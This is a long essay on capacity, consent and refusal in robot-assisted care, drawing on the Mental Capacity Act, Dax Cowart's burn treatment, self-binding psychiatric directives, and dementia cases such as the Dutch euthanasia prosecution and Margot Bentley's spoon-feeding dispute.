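A machine can detect reasons to doubt someone's capacity without finding that she lacks it. The woman might give opposite answers a minute apart, think her bed is a boat, or be far more confused than she was yesterday. A finding of incapacity goes further because it allows other people to overrule her. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a carer who overrules her only if the carer has taken reasonable steps to establish that she lacks capacity, and reasonably believes both that she lacks it and that the care is in her best interests. A carer who relied only on a robot's rating of low capacity would almost certainly not meet these conditions.

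Suppose that 1,000 people refuse care, that 50 of them lack capacity, and that a detector classifies 90% of each group correctly. It flags 45 people who lack capacity and 95 who have it. If a flag prompts a carer to come and talk to the person, those 95 people have an unnecessary conversation, but if it allows the robot to continue, the robot overrides 95 people who had the right to refuse. *Translation and validation of a German version of the Hopkins Competency Assessment* similarly recommends using assessments made by people mainly to identify who needs a full evaluation.

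An AI caregiver should not doubt a person's capacity to decide merely because their refusal is unwise or their speech is unclear. *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia* warns that clinicians may misjudge people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, as incompetent because these patients cannot put their reasoning into words. A robot adds another source of error, because its speech recogniser may fail on a man with dysarthria, and that failure should not be mistaken for his failure to communicate.

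While the person's capacity is in doubt, the machine should keep both choices open as far as it can. The High Court held that doctors should care for a patient according to her best interests while they resolve such a doubt. For Ms B, this meant leaving the ventilator on, because her death would have been irreversible. For a wash, it usually means stopping, since the wash can start again in half an hour.

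The machine can then make the decision easier, for example by replacing "Do you wish to proceed with your transfer, given the risk of skin breakdown?" with "Bed or chair?" and a picture of each. It can also ask what she thinks may happen if she stays in bed. If she answers, "I might get sore, but I'm tired," she has shown that she understands the risk and has weighed it. Some people agree to everything, so it helps to ask separately whether she wants the bed and whether she wants the chair. If she says yes to both, she has not yet chosen.

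*Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* suggests that researchers avoid assessing people with dementia in the late afternoon and evening, when their symptoms can worsen. A robot could wait until morning to ask about that day's bath, but it can't put off a question about a lift already under way.

Asking again can become pressure if the robot repeats its question until the woman says yes, because no refusal would settle the question. It should ask again only if something has changed, for example if she has calmed down, her pain has eased, or her daughter has joined by phone to help her understand.

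If the doubt remains and the decision matters, the robot should call someone who can assess her. It should tell that person what it observed, including her exact words and any new medicine, because a score alone would give them nothing to check. If nobody answers, the presumption of capacity still applies, and the robot's doubt does not permit it to lift her.

The hardest case is a man alone at night who seems delirious and keeps pulling off the oxygen mask he needs. Leaving it off may kill him, but holding it on by force could repeat what happened to Catherine Shine. The robot can call an ambulance, keep the mask within his reach, and go on explaining in short sentences what it is for. The robot's own estimate of his capacity is too weak a basis for holding him down.

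## Treatments that are expected to hurt

Some care hurts even when it is done well. A man who agrees to let a robot stretch his stiff elbow knows beforehand that it will be painful, and probably also that he will cry out or tell the robot to stop. When he does, his therapist may think he agreed to this in advance and let the robot carry on. The cry is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, since he would probably cry out either way. But he still has the right to stop the treatment, even though he expected to want to.

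### What an expected cry is worth

Suppose the man has 1,000 stretches over several months and wants the robot to stop during 50 of them. He yells during all 50, but the stretching hurts so much that he also yells during 760 of the other 950. He therefore wants the robot to stop in 50 of the 810 stretches when he yells, so a yell raises the probability that he wants to stop only from 5% to about 6%.

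Suppose a robot washes him 1,000 times and he again wants it to stop during 50. He yells during those 50 washes and only 95 others, so he wants the robot to stop in 50 of the 145 washes when he yells, or about 34%. A yell is much better evidence of a refusal when the care does not normally hurt.

Given the harms assumed earlier, a 6% chance that he wants to stop still justifies a pause, provided the pause does little harm. But a robot that paused at every yell would interrupt four stretches in five, and the man might give up the treatment. He can avoid this by agreeing on a separate word for pain, such as "sore", and keeping "stop" for when he means it. If he then says "stop" during 45 of the 50 stretches he wants to end, and out of habit during 19 others, he means it in 45 of 64 cases, or about 70%.

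That deals with the evidence, but not with the man's right to stop. Someone who expects to object has not agreed that others may ignore the objection, just as a guest who expects to want to leave a party early has not agreed that the host may lock the door. He may also know that a treatment will hurt without knowing how much. And he foresaw an ache in his elbow, so his agreement does not cover a sharp pain in his wrist, however often he has yelled before.

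### Dax Cowart

In 1973, a propane explosion in East Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned more than two-thirds of Cowart's body. He was 25, and his injuries left him blind and without the use of his hands. *Dax Cowart died* (Abbott, 2019) describes 14 months of treatment that included chlorinated baths and daily removal of dead tissue, with minimal pain relief. Cowart repeatedly refused the treatment, asked to die, and physically fought the staff. When he asked to phone a lawyer, they told him that patients could not use the telephone at the nurses' station.

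According to Bioethics Today's *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)*, Cowart's doctors disregarded his pleas on the grounds that he was incompetent. After almost a year, they called in a psychiatrist, Dr White, to declare him incompetent. White found him competent, as did a second psychiatrist, but the treatment continued. Parsi and Winslade also conclude in *Why Dax's Case Still Matters* that he clearly had capacity.

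In a 1996 public conversation with the legal scholar Robert Burt, published as *Confronting Death*, Cowart said he had several reasons for refusing treatment, but the overriding one was pain "so far beyond any pain that I ever knew was possible". He had assumed that doctors would never let a patient suffer like that, and later learned that they could have done much more to relieve it. He knew the pain would end eventually, but was not willing to bear it for that long.

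His second reason, which mattered much less to him, was that he believed life as a blind and disfigured man would not be worth living. He later said he had been wrong about this. He became a lawyer, wrote poetry, took up karate and thought himself happier than most people. But it took seven years for life to seem worth living, and he attempted suicide at least twice in that time.

None of this persuaded him that the doctors had been right. Several times a year he asked himself whether, in the same circumstances and knowing what he now knew, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. His answer was always "a resounding yes". He believed the doctors had honestly tried to act in his interest, but he was not grateful to them for overriding him.

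In the 1984 film *Dax's Case*, Duane Larson, who directed the Galveston burn unit where Cowart was a patient, said that no other burn patient had made it so clear that they really wanted to die. When treating other critically ill patients, he could not help remembering Cowart and wondering "should I stop or should I continue". He called this an ongoing battle that doctors had to decide for each patient individually, and he did not claim that the outcome had vindicated Cowart's treatment.

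People who override a refusal often expect the patient to thank them later. The spinal surgeon in Ms B's case made the same argument. Cowart is only one man, and others with similar burns may well be glad their doctors persisted. But his case shows that a patient can recover, enjoy the life that treatment made possible, and still think nobody had the right to force the treatment on him.

Burt's subtler objection to simply obeying Cowart was that a newly disabled person often shares the prejudices of people who have never been disabled. Cowart had told his mother that he would end up selling pencils on a street corner. Burt thought that anyone hearing such a refusal should ask the reasons, argue if necessary, and take time to fix what they could. This is close to soft paternalism, because it treats the choice as possibly ill-informed. It is a good reason to introduce Cowart to blind people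 with jobs, but a weaker reason to continue the baths, since he was refusing mainly because of the pain, which he knew more about than anyone else in the room.

The two men agreed that the patient must make the final decision, but disagreed about how long others may delay it. With pain like his, Cowart said, an hour was an eternity, and he would have allowed a day at most. Without such pain, he would have accepted weeks or months of discussion, but not years. He also feared that doctors would always use the full time allowed. The acceptable delay therefore depends on what the person has to endure in the meantime. Once a robot has stopped stretching a man's elbow, there is no hurry to settle whether he is right to refuse, but Cowart had to endure another bath each day that his treatment was debated.

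One episode in the burn ward suggests a better approach. The ward's director wanted to operate on Cowart's fingers, but Cowart refused because earlier operations had hurt so much. A medical student who visited him every day asked why he had refused, and then whether he would agree if someone could guarantee to keep him out of pain. The director eventually promised as much pain relief as was safe. Cowart agreed to the operation, and the director kept his word. Cowart might have accepted the baths after a similar offer, since he told the audience that he could perhaps have been persuaded with pain relief and better support.

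### What happens when patients have control

A nurse or a robot could give patients more say over painful treatment without letting them abandon it. Several experiments, most of them small, have tried this.

The most relevant study, *Procedural burn pain intensity and its covariates* (Sutherland, 1993), followed ten adults in a California burn unit. During dressing changes, nurses washed the patients' wounds on some days, and the patients washed their own on others. The patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 throughout the washing. Their ratings averaged 8.18 when nurses did the washing and 5.30 when they did it themselves, and all ten had significantly less pain when they did it themselves. They gave the maximum score in 54 of 211 ratings when nurses washed them, and in 1 of 183 when they washed themselves.

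Neither poorer washing nor more pain medication seems to explain why patients hurt less on days when they washed their own wounds. Raters who did not know who had washed the wounds found no significant difference in how well it was done, and patients received similar amounts of opioids on both kinds of day. It remains unclear what made the difference. Patients washing their own burns can stop whenever they like, but they can also press more lightly and know where the cloth will go next.

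Not every patient wanted control. Seven preferred to wash themselves, two preferred to have the nurses do it, and one was divided. Some doubted their own skill or could not bring themselves to inflict severe pain. One liked doing the morning wash but was too exhausted to do another in the evening. A washing robot that the patient steers would suit most of these people, as long as they can hand the task back.

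The evidence from children is weaker. *Efficacy and cultural appropriateness of psychosocial interventions for paediatric burn patients*, a 2020 review, describes a 1983 experiment by Kavanagh. Four burned children controlled suitable parts of their treatment and could tell from a nurse's clothing when it was coming, while staff controlled the treatment of five others and gave them as little warning as possible. In the first two weeks, the children with control needed less pain medicine and showed fewer signs of poor adjustment. But Kavanagh did not assign the children to groups at random, and burns covered an average of 23% of the body in the group with control, compared with 38% in the other group. That could explain much of the result. The later trials in the review mostly tested other methods, such as games, virtual reality, music and hypnosis, so they provide little evidence about control.

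Dentists commonly agree on a stop signal with patients, usually a raised hand. According to Dental Protection, which advises dentists, such signals reduce anxiety even in patients who never use them. Times Higher Education reported that the psychologist Stan Lindsay gave some patients a leaflet explaining how to stop the dentist instantly with a signal, and that their anxiety fell both before and after the appointment. The leaflet also described how dentists manage pain, which may explain some of the drop. The result is consistent with *Sense of control buffers against stress*, in which two studies with 768 adults from the general population link a greater sense of control with lower stress. Lower anxiety does not necessarily mean less pain, though, and neither dental source shows that a signal makes drilling hurt less.

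The best test of whether people misuse the power to stop comes from exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear until it frightens them less. Therapists long believed that a patient must stay in the feared situation until the anxiety subsides, because leaving would reinforce the fear. In 1986 Rachman and colleagues tested this on people with agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to escape from. According to Bados López's *Revision de algunas creencias en el tratamiento cognitivo-conductual de la agorafobia*, one group stayed until their anxiety had fallen to half its peak or less. The other group left as calmly as they could when their anxiety reached 70 out of 100, and returned when it had dropped to 25.

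After eight sessions, both groups had improved equally on measures of avoidance, confidence, depression and fear, and they were still doing equally well three months later. The patients who could leave felt more in control and reported less fear during the sessions. Three of the seven never left, and the other four left only 13 times in 128 trials. On the next attempt after leaving, they were less afraid and had less urge to leave. An earlier experiment by de Silva and Rachman gave similar results, with both groups doing better than people on a waiting list.

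The group that could leave had only seven people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the treatments. Bados López also warns that staying away for long is harmful, and these patients always went back. But the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that patients will flee as soon as they are told they can leave.

None of these experiments let people give up a treatment they needed. The burn patients still had to have their wounds washed, the dental patients raised a hand to ask for a break, and the people with agoraphobia were expected to return. The findings support letting patients pause and giving them some control. They don't show that a man who is free to abandon his exercises will finish them, and some people surely won't.

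### The stiff elbow

The man with the rehabilitation robot and his therapist should settle much of his treatment plan before the first session. They agree that the robot may extend his elbow to within 30 degrees of straight, hold each stretch for up to ten seconds, and do up to twelve repetitions. He can lower any of these limits during a session just by saying so, but the robot raises them only between sessions, when his arm is at rest and nobody is urging him on.

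He also settles on his two words, "sore" for easing off without ending the session and "stop" for halting it. He should practise both while the robot is barely pulling, so that he knows they work. The robot must not require these exact words. If he shouts "enough" or tries to wrench his arm away, it should treat that as "stop", because people in pain forget what they rehearsed. If he has trouble speaking, he can squeeze a rubber bulb in his other hand.

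Suppose he says "sore" during the seventh stretch. The robot immediately backs off by five degrees and asks whether that is better. He says yes, so it finishes the stretch at that angle and keeps to the gentler limit for the next one. During the ninth he says "stop". The robot takes the force off, lets his arm rest in a comfortable position and tells him that it has stopped. It gives him half a minute to recover before asking, "Would you like to finish for today, carry on more gently, or carry on as before?" If he doesn't answer, the robot ends the session.

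If he chooses to carry on, he has given new consent, and "stop" works as it did before. The robot should offer this choice only if the pain is the kind he expected. If the pain is sharp, is in a new place, or does not fade once the robot stops applying force, the robot may be injuring him. It should then not continue, even if he wants it to, until a therapist has looked at the arm.

Sutherland's findings suggest going further and letting him control the robot himself, for example with a dial in his good hand. Some of the burn patients found they could not hurt themselves enough, so he might stretch his elbow less than the robot would. The therapist can check for this by measuring how far the elbow straightens each week.

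The harder problem is a man who says "stop" at the third repetition every day. Leaving an exposure therapy session does little harm if the patient comes back, but doing only three of twelve prescribed stretches may not be enough to keep the elbow from stiffening. The therapist should find out what makes him stop, as the medical student did with Cowart, and change it. He may need a painkiller half an hour beforehand, or two short sessions instead of one long one. If he understands the likely result and still wants to do only three, the therapist should accept his decision.

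He might dislike that freedom himself. On a good morning, he could tell the robot, "If I say stop before the tenth one, ignore me. I always give up too soon."

### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

An instruction like his is called a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him even if he begs. They obey, and he survives.

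In medicine, the idea is used mainly in psychiatry. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that people with a mental illness can use such a directive to consent in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. They write the directive with their treatment team and cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. German law makes ordinary advance directives binding but has no explicit rules for self-binding ones.

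*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the people most likely to use these directives. Bipolar disorder causes episodes of mania and depression, and between episodes most people can think clearly about what happened. A questionnaire went to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK in 2017, and 932 people with the diagnosis completed it. Of these, 719 (77%) thought it a good idea for an advance care plan to stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, 120 were undecided and 90 were against.

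The researchers also analysed the reasons 565 people gave. Of the 463 who were in favour, 411 said illness distorted their thinking. One described wanting to die when depressed but not when well. Another had given staff permission to detain them and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." People who had experienced compulsion were no less supportive than the rest. Among those in favour, 36% had been detained in hospital, compared with 25% of those against.

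Only 65 people were opposed, but their reasons deserve serious consideration. Twenty-six said a person's thinking during an episode could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic and felt it moved life forward, but did not expect to convince a psychiatrist of that. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". About half of the opponents raised practical worries, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the plan.

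Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list, who included carers, completed a questionnaire, and most respondents were white British women. The question was also somewhat leading because it began with the statement that some people think such statements are a good idea. More importantly, it didn't mention force or detention, so someone could answer yes while thinking of a plan to stay out of hospital, and a few of the comments read that way. Still, most people who explained their answers clearly understood that staff would overrule them and wanted that to happen.

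But they did not ask doctors to overrule a person who can still decide. Gergel and colleagues found that in most answers, respondents assumed the illness would first take away their ability to make the decision. Some scholars have proposed directives that would apply whether or not the person had capacity, but the survey offers little support for them.

van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed Dutch patients and professionals with experience of legally enforceable directives, and Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared research of this kind from three European countries. Studies like these record what people think of self-binding. Whether it gets them treated sooner, prevents suicides or leaves them feeling betrayed is a separate matter, and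 answering it would take a comparison of what happens to people with and without directives.

### Birth plans and epidurals

Some women refuse pain relief before labour starts. Suppose a pregnant woman writes in her birth plan that she does not want an epidural (an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body) and that the midwives should refuse if she begs for one. She then begs for an epidural eight hours into labour.

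She predicted both the pain and the begging, so her begging is weaker evidence that she has changed her mind than it would be from someone who had written nothing. She may also regret the epidural afterwards. But the midwives can ask her between contractions whether she has changed her mind. If she understands what she is asking for and confirms it, they know what she wants now.

Ulysses' crew had to keep him tied up, and a psychiatric team may have to hold a patient down, but the midwives would only have to withhold pain relief. That makes her earlier wishes easier to enforce, but enforcing them is no kinder, because she would be left in pain that someone nearby could relieve. Labour pain is also not a good reason to presume that she lacks capacity, as the English Court of Appeal made clear when it questioned the 1996 ruling. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance decision to refuse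 treatment does not apply while the person has the capacity to decide, so in England her request would replace the plan.

She could still make a more modest plan, asking the midwife to remind her once why she wanted to avoid an epidural, suggest another form of pain relief, and then do what she asks. This would protect her from deciding at the peak of one contraction. The reminder should not turn into an hour of negotiation, for the reason Cowart gave Burt.

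### When the later self knows more

These cases can look alike because in each, a person predicts while calm that they will say something different while suffering, and asks others to follow what they say now. The argument for doing so is strong when the later state is temporary, when the person knows from experience what it does to them, and when it damages their judgment. A woman who gave away her savings in two of her four manic episodes is well placed to say what should happen in a fifth, and she learned nothing new about money from being manic.

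The argument for following a person's earlier instructions is much weaker when the person has since learned something they could not have known then. Before the explosion, Cowart might have signed a paper telling doctors to save his life whatever he said later, but he would have signed it without knowing that such pain was possible. Holding him to it would favour the judgment he made when he knew less. A woman in her first labour is in a similar position. A woman in her third knew far more about what she was refusing when she wrote her birth plan, so the plan deserves more weight, though not enough to override what she says during labour.

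Pain is one of the main burdens of the treatment, so the person in pain has better evidence about that burden than anyone who is comfortable. This makes pain different from mania, although defenders of binding directives will say it isn't, because pain can also impair judgment. Even survivors lose some of their knowledge of how bad the pain was. Cowart said that he could no longer fully appreciate what badly burned patients go through, because the mind blocks out much of the pain. Someone who has been through a treatment before can therefore still underestimate it when writing a directive.

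People can also expect a treatment to be worse than it is. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (2025) cites evidence that people with panic disorder systematically overestimate how afraid they will be. A patient who wants to flee at the start of her first session may be acting on a prediction that she would correct if she stayed another ten minutes. This is a reason to encourage her to stay, but it doesn't justify locking her in. Rachman's patients could leave, calm down and go back, and they improved just as much. If that holds for other treatments, people gain little by binding themselves to continue.

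It is not always clear whether a change of mind reflects learning or distortion. The survey respondent who valued being manic would say that mania taught them something about how they want to live. A workable test is whether the person has capacity at the time. If they do, their present refusal should stand, whatever they wrote earlier. If they don't, their earlier directive is good evidence of what they would want, at least when the loss of capacity is temporary and they will later be able to judge the result. How much the directive should count is less clear when the loss is permanent.

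By this test, the robot should not accept the man's instruction to ignore his requests to stop until the tenth stretch. He will have capacity throughout, and at the eighth stretch he will know how it feels. The robot can instead agree to remind him once, after it has stopped applying force, "You asked me to remind you that you want to be able to button your own shirt." It then asks whether he wants to go on.

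A self-binding directive would be more useful to the man who becomes delirious and pulls off his oxygen mask. After recovering from one episode, he can write that he wants people to keep the mask on next time, and describe how he behaves when he is confused. He should date the directive and review it after each episode. The robot still should not hold him down, but it can show the directive to the ambulance crew, and they can examine him and decide whether this is the situation he meant.

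## Dementia and the conflict between earlier wishes and present refusal

Someone with advanced dementia will not recover, so she can't look back and judge whether her earlier instructions were right, as a man who recovers from delirium can with his instructions about the oxygen mask. Suppose the person who has lain in soiled sheets since morning is a woman who wrote ten years ago, "Always keep me clean, even if I fight you." She no longer remembers writing it. When the robot starts to wash her, she says "stop" and pushes its arm away.

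Philosophers have argued for forty years about whether instructions like hers still have authority. They usually discuss life-saving treatment, and most of their examples involve people who had earlier refused it, so their conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to washing her.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, wrote about visiting Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who remembered very little but seemed to him remarkably happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) made her famous in *Life's Dominion* (1993) by imagining that, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if she ever developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably give her more of a life she enjoys. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the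 Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, Dworkin accepted that withholding them may seem cruel, but thought it crueller to ignore her document.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains the distinction behind Dworkin's conclusion. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying music or avoiding boredom. Critical interests concern the success of what a person values, whether or not she is aware of it. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. But a woman's enjoyment of dolls at six, an experiential interest, is no reason to give her dolls as an adult. Margo's pleasure in her days is an experiential interest, while her wish to avoid the indignity of dementia is a critical one. Dworkin held that the critical interest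 is still hers, and matters more, even though she can no longer understand it.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin (1986) argued that we should respect choices that seem bad for the person making them because autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own values. He rejected the common explanation that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them, such as smoking when they would rather not. On this view, someone with serious dementia has lost the ability that autonomy protects, so overriding her present choices does not violate her autonomy, although she still has a right to care that serves her best interests. But her right to autonomy still covers decisions about her present treatment that she made while she had that ability. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.

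Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is competent, Dworkin would give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. If the accident that made the transfusion necessary also deranged him, Dworkin thought giving it would violate his autonomy, because he is in no state to revoke the document. Dworkin accepted that the same reasoning applies to a person with dementia who pleads to live. He wrote that others might find it inhumane to refuse her, but that giving way would violate her autonomy.

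Precedent autonomy covers fewer people than it might seem to. Dworkin required that the person had actually made a decision that anticipated her present circumstances, and did not accept guesses based on her character. She must also have lost the general ability to live by her values, not just the ability to make one particular decision.

### Dresser and the interests of the present person

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, also from 1986, that courts were paying too much attention to what patients used to want. When a healthy woman decides which conditions would make her life worth living, she thinks of the abilities and activities she has now. Illness can change her goals and her idea of a good life, but she can change her instructions to match only while she is competent. Dresser therefore wanted decisions to follow a patient's present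 interests. She also argued that a decision made today can improve the rest of a patient's life but not the part she has already lived. Dworkin answers with the example of the sailor's boat, in which people can still do something today for the sake of what the sailor cared about.

One of Dresser's examples is Earle Spring, a 78-year-old nursing home patient with dementia who needed dialysis to survive. He sometimes physically resisted it, and staff had to sedate him heavily. His wife and son said he would have wanted the dialysis stopped, and a Massachusetts court agreed, although there was no clear evidence that he had ever said so. According to press reports, he had told his nurses that he wanted to live. Spring may well have wanted to live and also hated the treatment that kept him alive. Similarly, a woman who pushes away a robot's arm as it tries to wash her is refusing its touch at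 that moment, but she may still want to be clean.

Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that people tend to overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being. Patients with dementia often adapt to lives they would once have dreaded. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, reply that this differs from adapting to a wheelchair, because a person with severe dementia, unlike a wheelchair user, can no longer reconsider her values and so has not revoked them. Some people also object to losing their minds, however contented they might be afterwards.

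Their reply shows that forgetting a value is different from rejecting it. It is a much weaker answer to Dresser's main point, because a frightening wash can be bad for a woman whether or not she has reconsidered her values.

Dresser also raised the more radical possibility that severe dementia turns the patient into a different person. If so, the woman's note would be an attempt to control what happens to someone else. Wijsbek and Nys answer that she is still the same human being, and the one she was worried about when she wrote the note. Dworkin conceded that many of his arguments would fail if identity did not survive dementia. Dresser's case for present interests does not require the patient to have become a different person, since one person's interests can change.

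### Jaworska and what people still value

Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that Dworkin had underestimated what people with dementia can still do. As she explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. People with Alzheimer's often lose the ability to act on their values before they lose the ability to hold them. A woman in the middle stages may be too forgetful to organise a visit from her grandchildren but still believe that family matters more than anything. If she once said she would rather die than lose her independence, but now cares mainly about her family, Jaworska would let her present values decide and have her caregivers help her act on them.

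Holding a value involves more than wanting something, so Jaworska's view leaves some choices unprotected. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin requires less of the person, because she considers control over one's own experience an important part of autonomy, and anyone who can still make choices can exercise that control. A defender of Dworkin can accept that such control matters but deny that it matters as much as living by one's convictions.

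For Dworkin, the woman in the soiled sheets can't revoke her note by protesting, so washing her respects her autonomy, although a carer might still stop out of kindness. Dresser would have the carer compare how washing her and leaving her in the soiled sheets would each affect her now. If she usually calms down within a minute and the sheets are giving her sores, the comparison favours washing her. If she screams throughout and is in no danger, it favours waiting. Jaworska would have the carer find out why she objects. If she is modest and does not want a stranger to see her undressed, her daughter could wash her instead. If she objects only because the water is cold, the carer could warm it.

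Jaworska's approach is the most useful of the three while a person can still show what she values, because it has the caregiver look for care she would accept. Late in the disease, she may show only comfort and fear, and then Dresser's comparison is a better guide. Dworkin is right that her old note still matters, but his argument is least attractive when following the note would frighten her.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

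The Netherlands has tested a patient's earlier request for euthanasia against her later physical reaction. Dutch law allows a doctor who meets certain requirements to end a patient's life at the patient's request, and a written request can replace a spoken one if the patient becomes unable to express her will. Doctors are never obliged to agree. Buijsen reports in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* that doctors notified the authorities of 947 cases involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, but acted on a written directive in only 14 of them.

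Wijsbek and Nys call the patient Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. When doctors diagnosed Mrs Cornel with Alzheimer's in 2012, she made a written request for euthanasia, to take effect when she could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed the condition to when she herself thought the time was right. She entered a nursing home in March 2016, aged 74. At night she banged on doors, looking for her husband. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die, but when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked three times whether she wanted help to die, she never said yes, and once replied that this would be going too far.

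Arends consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family, who all agreed that the conditions in the directive were met. On the day, she secretly put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee so that she would not panic or resist. According to Buijsen, Mrs Cornel drew back when Arends inserted a drip, then woke and tried to sit up as the drug entered her vein, and her family helped to hold her down. Wijsbek and Nys give a gentler account: she half rose and her son-in-law laid her back. Arends first reported physical resistance but later said it could have been a shock reaction, and an anaesthetist agreed that it was a reflex.

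A review committee found the directive too unclear to justify euthanasia, and held that Arends should have stopped to consider what the movements meant. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, partly because she had not tried to discuss her intention with her patient. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors charged her with unlawful euthanasia and, alternatively, murder. The district court in The Hague acquitted her. It held that she did not have to ask a patient in this condition to confirm the request, because requiring this would make the directive pointless.

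Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) explain in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that the case then went to the country's highest court to clarify the law, with no further consequences for Arends. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal. The court held that a directive must specifically request euthanasia for a time when advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing her will, but doctors may interpret unclear wording in light of her circumstances. Her later words or actions can still rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she described. The judges added that a doctor may give medication beforehand because the patient may behave irrationally or unpredictably. They also quashed the disciplinary warning.

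Buijsen criticises the judges for relying on twenty-year-old parliamentary papers and ignoring fundamental rights, including the right to life. He also questions whether a reasonably skilled doctor would make no attempt to tell her patient what she was about to do. Wijsbek and Nys defend the ruling. They think it made no sense to ask Mrs Cornel for confirmation, because she no longer understood what euthanasia was or recognised herself in a mirror. Still, they find it disturbing to kill a conscious person who does not know it is about to happen.

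Mrs Cornel's suffering makes the case a poor test of the philosophers' dispute. Margo's past and present interests conflicted because she was happy, but Mrs Cornel was mostly anxious and despairing, so Dresser's approach might also have supported euthanasia. We can learn more from the case about how to treat an ambiguous movement. If Buijsen's account is right, she first drew back when a pause would still have been safe, and the review committee was right to expect one. The secret sedative is harder to defend. It may have spared her panic, but it also prevented anyone from finding out how she would have responded while fully awake.

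### Margot Bentley and the spoon

Margot Bentley was a Canadian nurse who had cared for people with Alzheimer's and did not want her life to end as theirs had. In 1991 she signed a statement asking others to let her die if she had no reasonable hope of recovering from extreme disability. It included the words "no nourishment or liquids". She had Alzheimer's by 1999. By 2013 she had not spoken for three years and spent her days slumped in a chair or bed, usually with her eyes closed.

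At meals, the staff of her care home rested a spoon or glass on her lower lip. They fed her if she opened her mouth, and if she kept it closed, they tried a couple more times and then stopped. Her husband and daughter asked a court to forbid the feeding, knowing that she would die within weeks without it.

The trial judge refused in 2014. He found that she could decide whether to eat and was consenting by opening her mouth. She preferred some flavours and ate different amounts at different times, which suggested to him more than a reflex. He found her 1991 statement unclear and thought its reference to artificial means of keeping her alive probably meant feeding tubes. A later document, which her husband found in 2011, rejected tube feeding but not spoon-feeding. A clearer directive would not have settled the matter, because directives in British Columbia cover health care and he classed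 spoon-feeding as personal care. He would have ruled the same way if she had lacked capacity.

Bentley's family appealed only on whether touching her lip with the spoon was battery. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia held in *Bentley v. Maplewood Seniors Care Society* (2015) that it was not, because her consent to eating also covered being prompted with the spoon. The court added that courts will try to follow a patient's wishes "in the 'here and now'", even against clear earlier directives. Bentley died in November 2016, according to Toujours Vivant-Not Dead Yet's *Bentley Case Summary*.

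Many Canadians were outraged. Hall (2016), in *Dementia, Decision-Making, and the Modern (Adult) Guardianship Paradigm*, quotes a Globe and Mail columnist who wrote that Bentley "did everything right" and that the care home was keeping her alive against her wishes. Hall thinks such reactions reflect Dworkin's view of Margo. She defends the ruling, but thinks the trial judge was really respecting an "embodied choice", which Bentley made with her body and which deserved respect whether or not it involved any reasoning.

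That is more convincing than the finding that Bentley had capacity. Under the English test, she could decide about food only if she understood that she would die without it. Opening her mouth for a flavour she liked showed that she accepted the spoon, but not that she understood this. Closing her mouth was an equally good reason to take the spoon away. A feeding robot could follow the staff's routine exactly and record what a patient accepts and refuses, so that family and doctors can judge whether the patient is choosing.

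In the Dutch case, Mrs Cornel's written request prevailed over her physical reaction, while in the Canadian case, Bentley's acceptance of food prevailed over her written refusal. The outcomes differed partly because Dutch law explicitly lets a document replace a spoken request, while British Columbia's law gave Bentley's family no similar provision for spoon-feeding. Bentley's behaviour was also much stronger evidence, since she had accepted food at meal after meal for years, while Mrs Cornel moved once or twice under sedation.

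### Refusing care and asking for force

In her imaginary document, Margo tells doctors to leave her alone. The woman in the soiled sheets instead wrote a note asking carers to physically handle her while she fights them. Following such a request needs more justification than following a refusal.

The main reason is that touching a person requires continuing permission and leaving her alone does not. A refusal signed in 1991 can therefore remain valid without renewal, but an earlier request for force has to serve as consent while the person is objecting. Dworkin would answer that someone with serious dementia can't revoke her earlier consent. Sun's argument about bodily integrity still applies, though, because it is the present woman who feels the hands on her wrists.

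Carrying out a request also requires more from other people than respecting a refusal. Patients can refuse treatment but can't demand it, so her note does not oblige a carer to struggle with her. In Dworkin's own example, doctors can respect the Jehovah's Witness by withholding blood, without restraining him. The woman may also have imagined only a few bad mornings when she wrote her note. Daily washing for three years would mean 1,095 washes, and she couldn't withdraw the note partway through.

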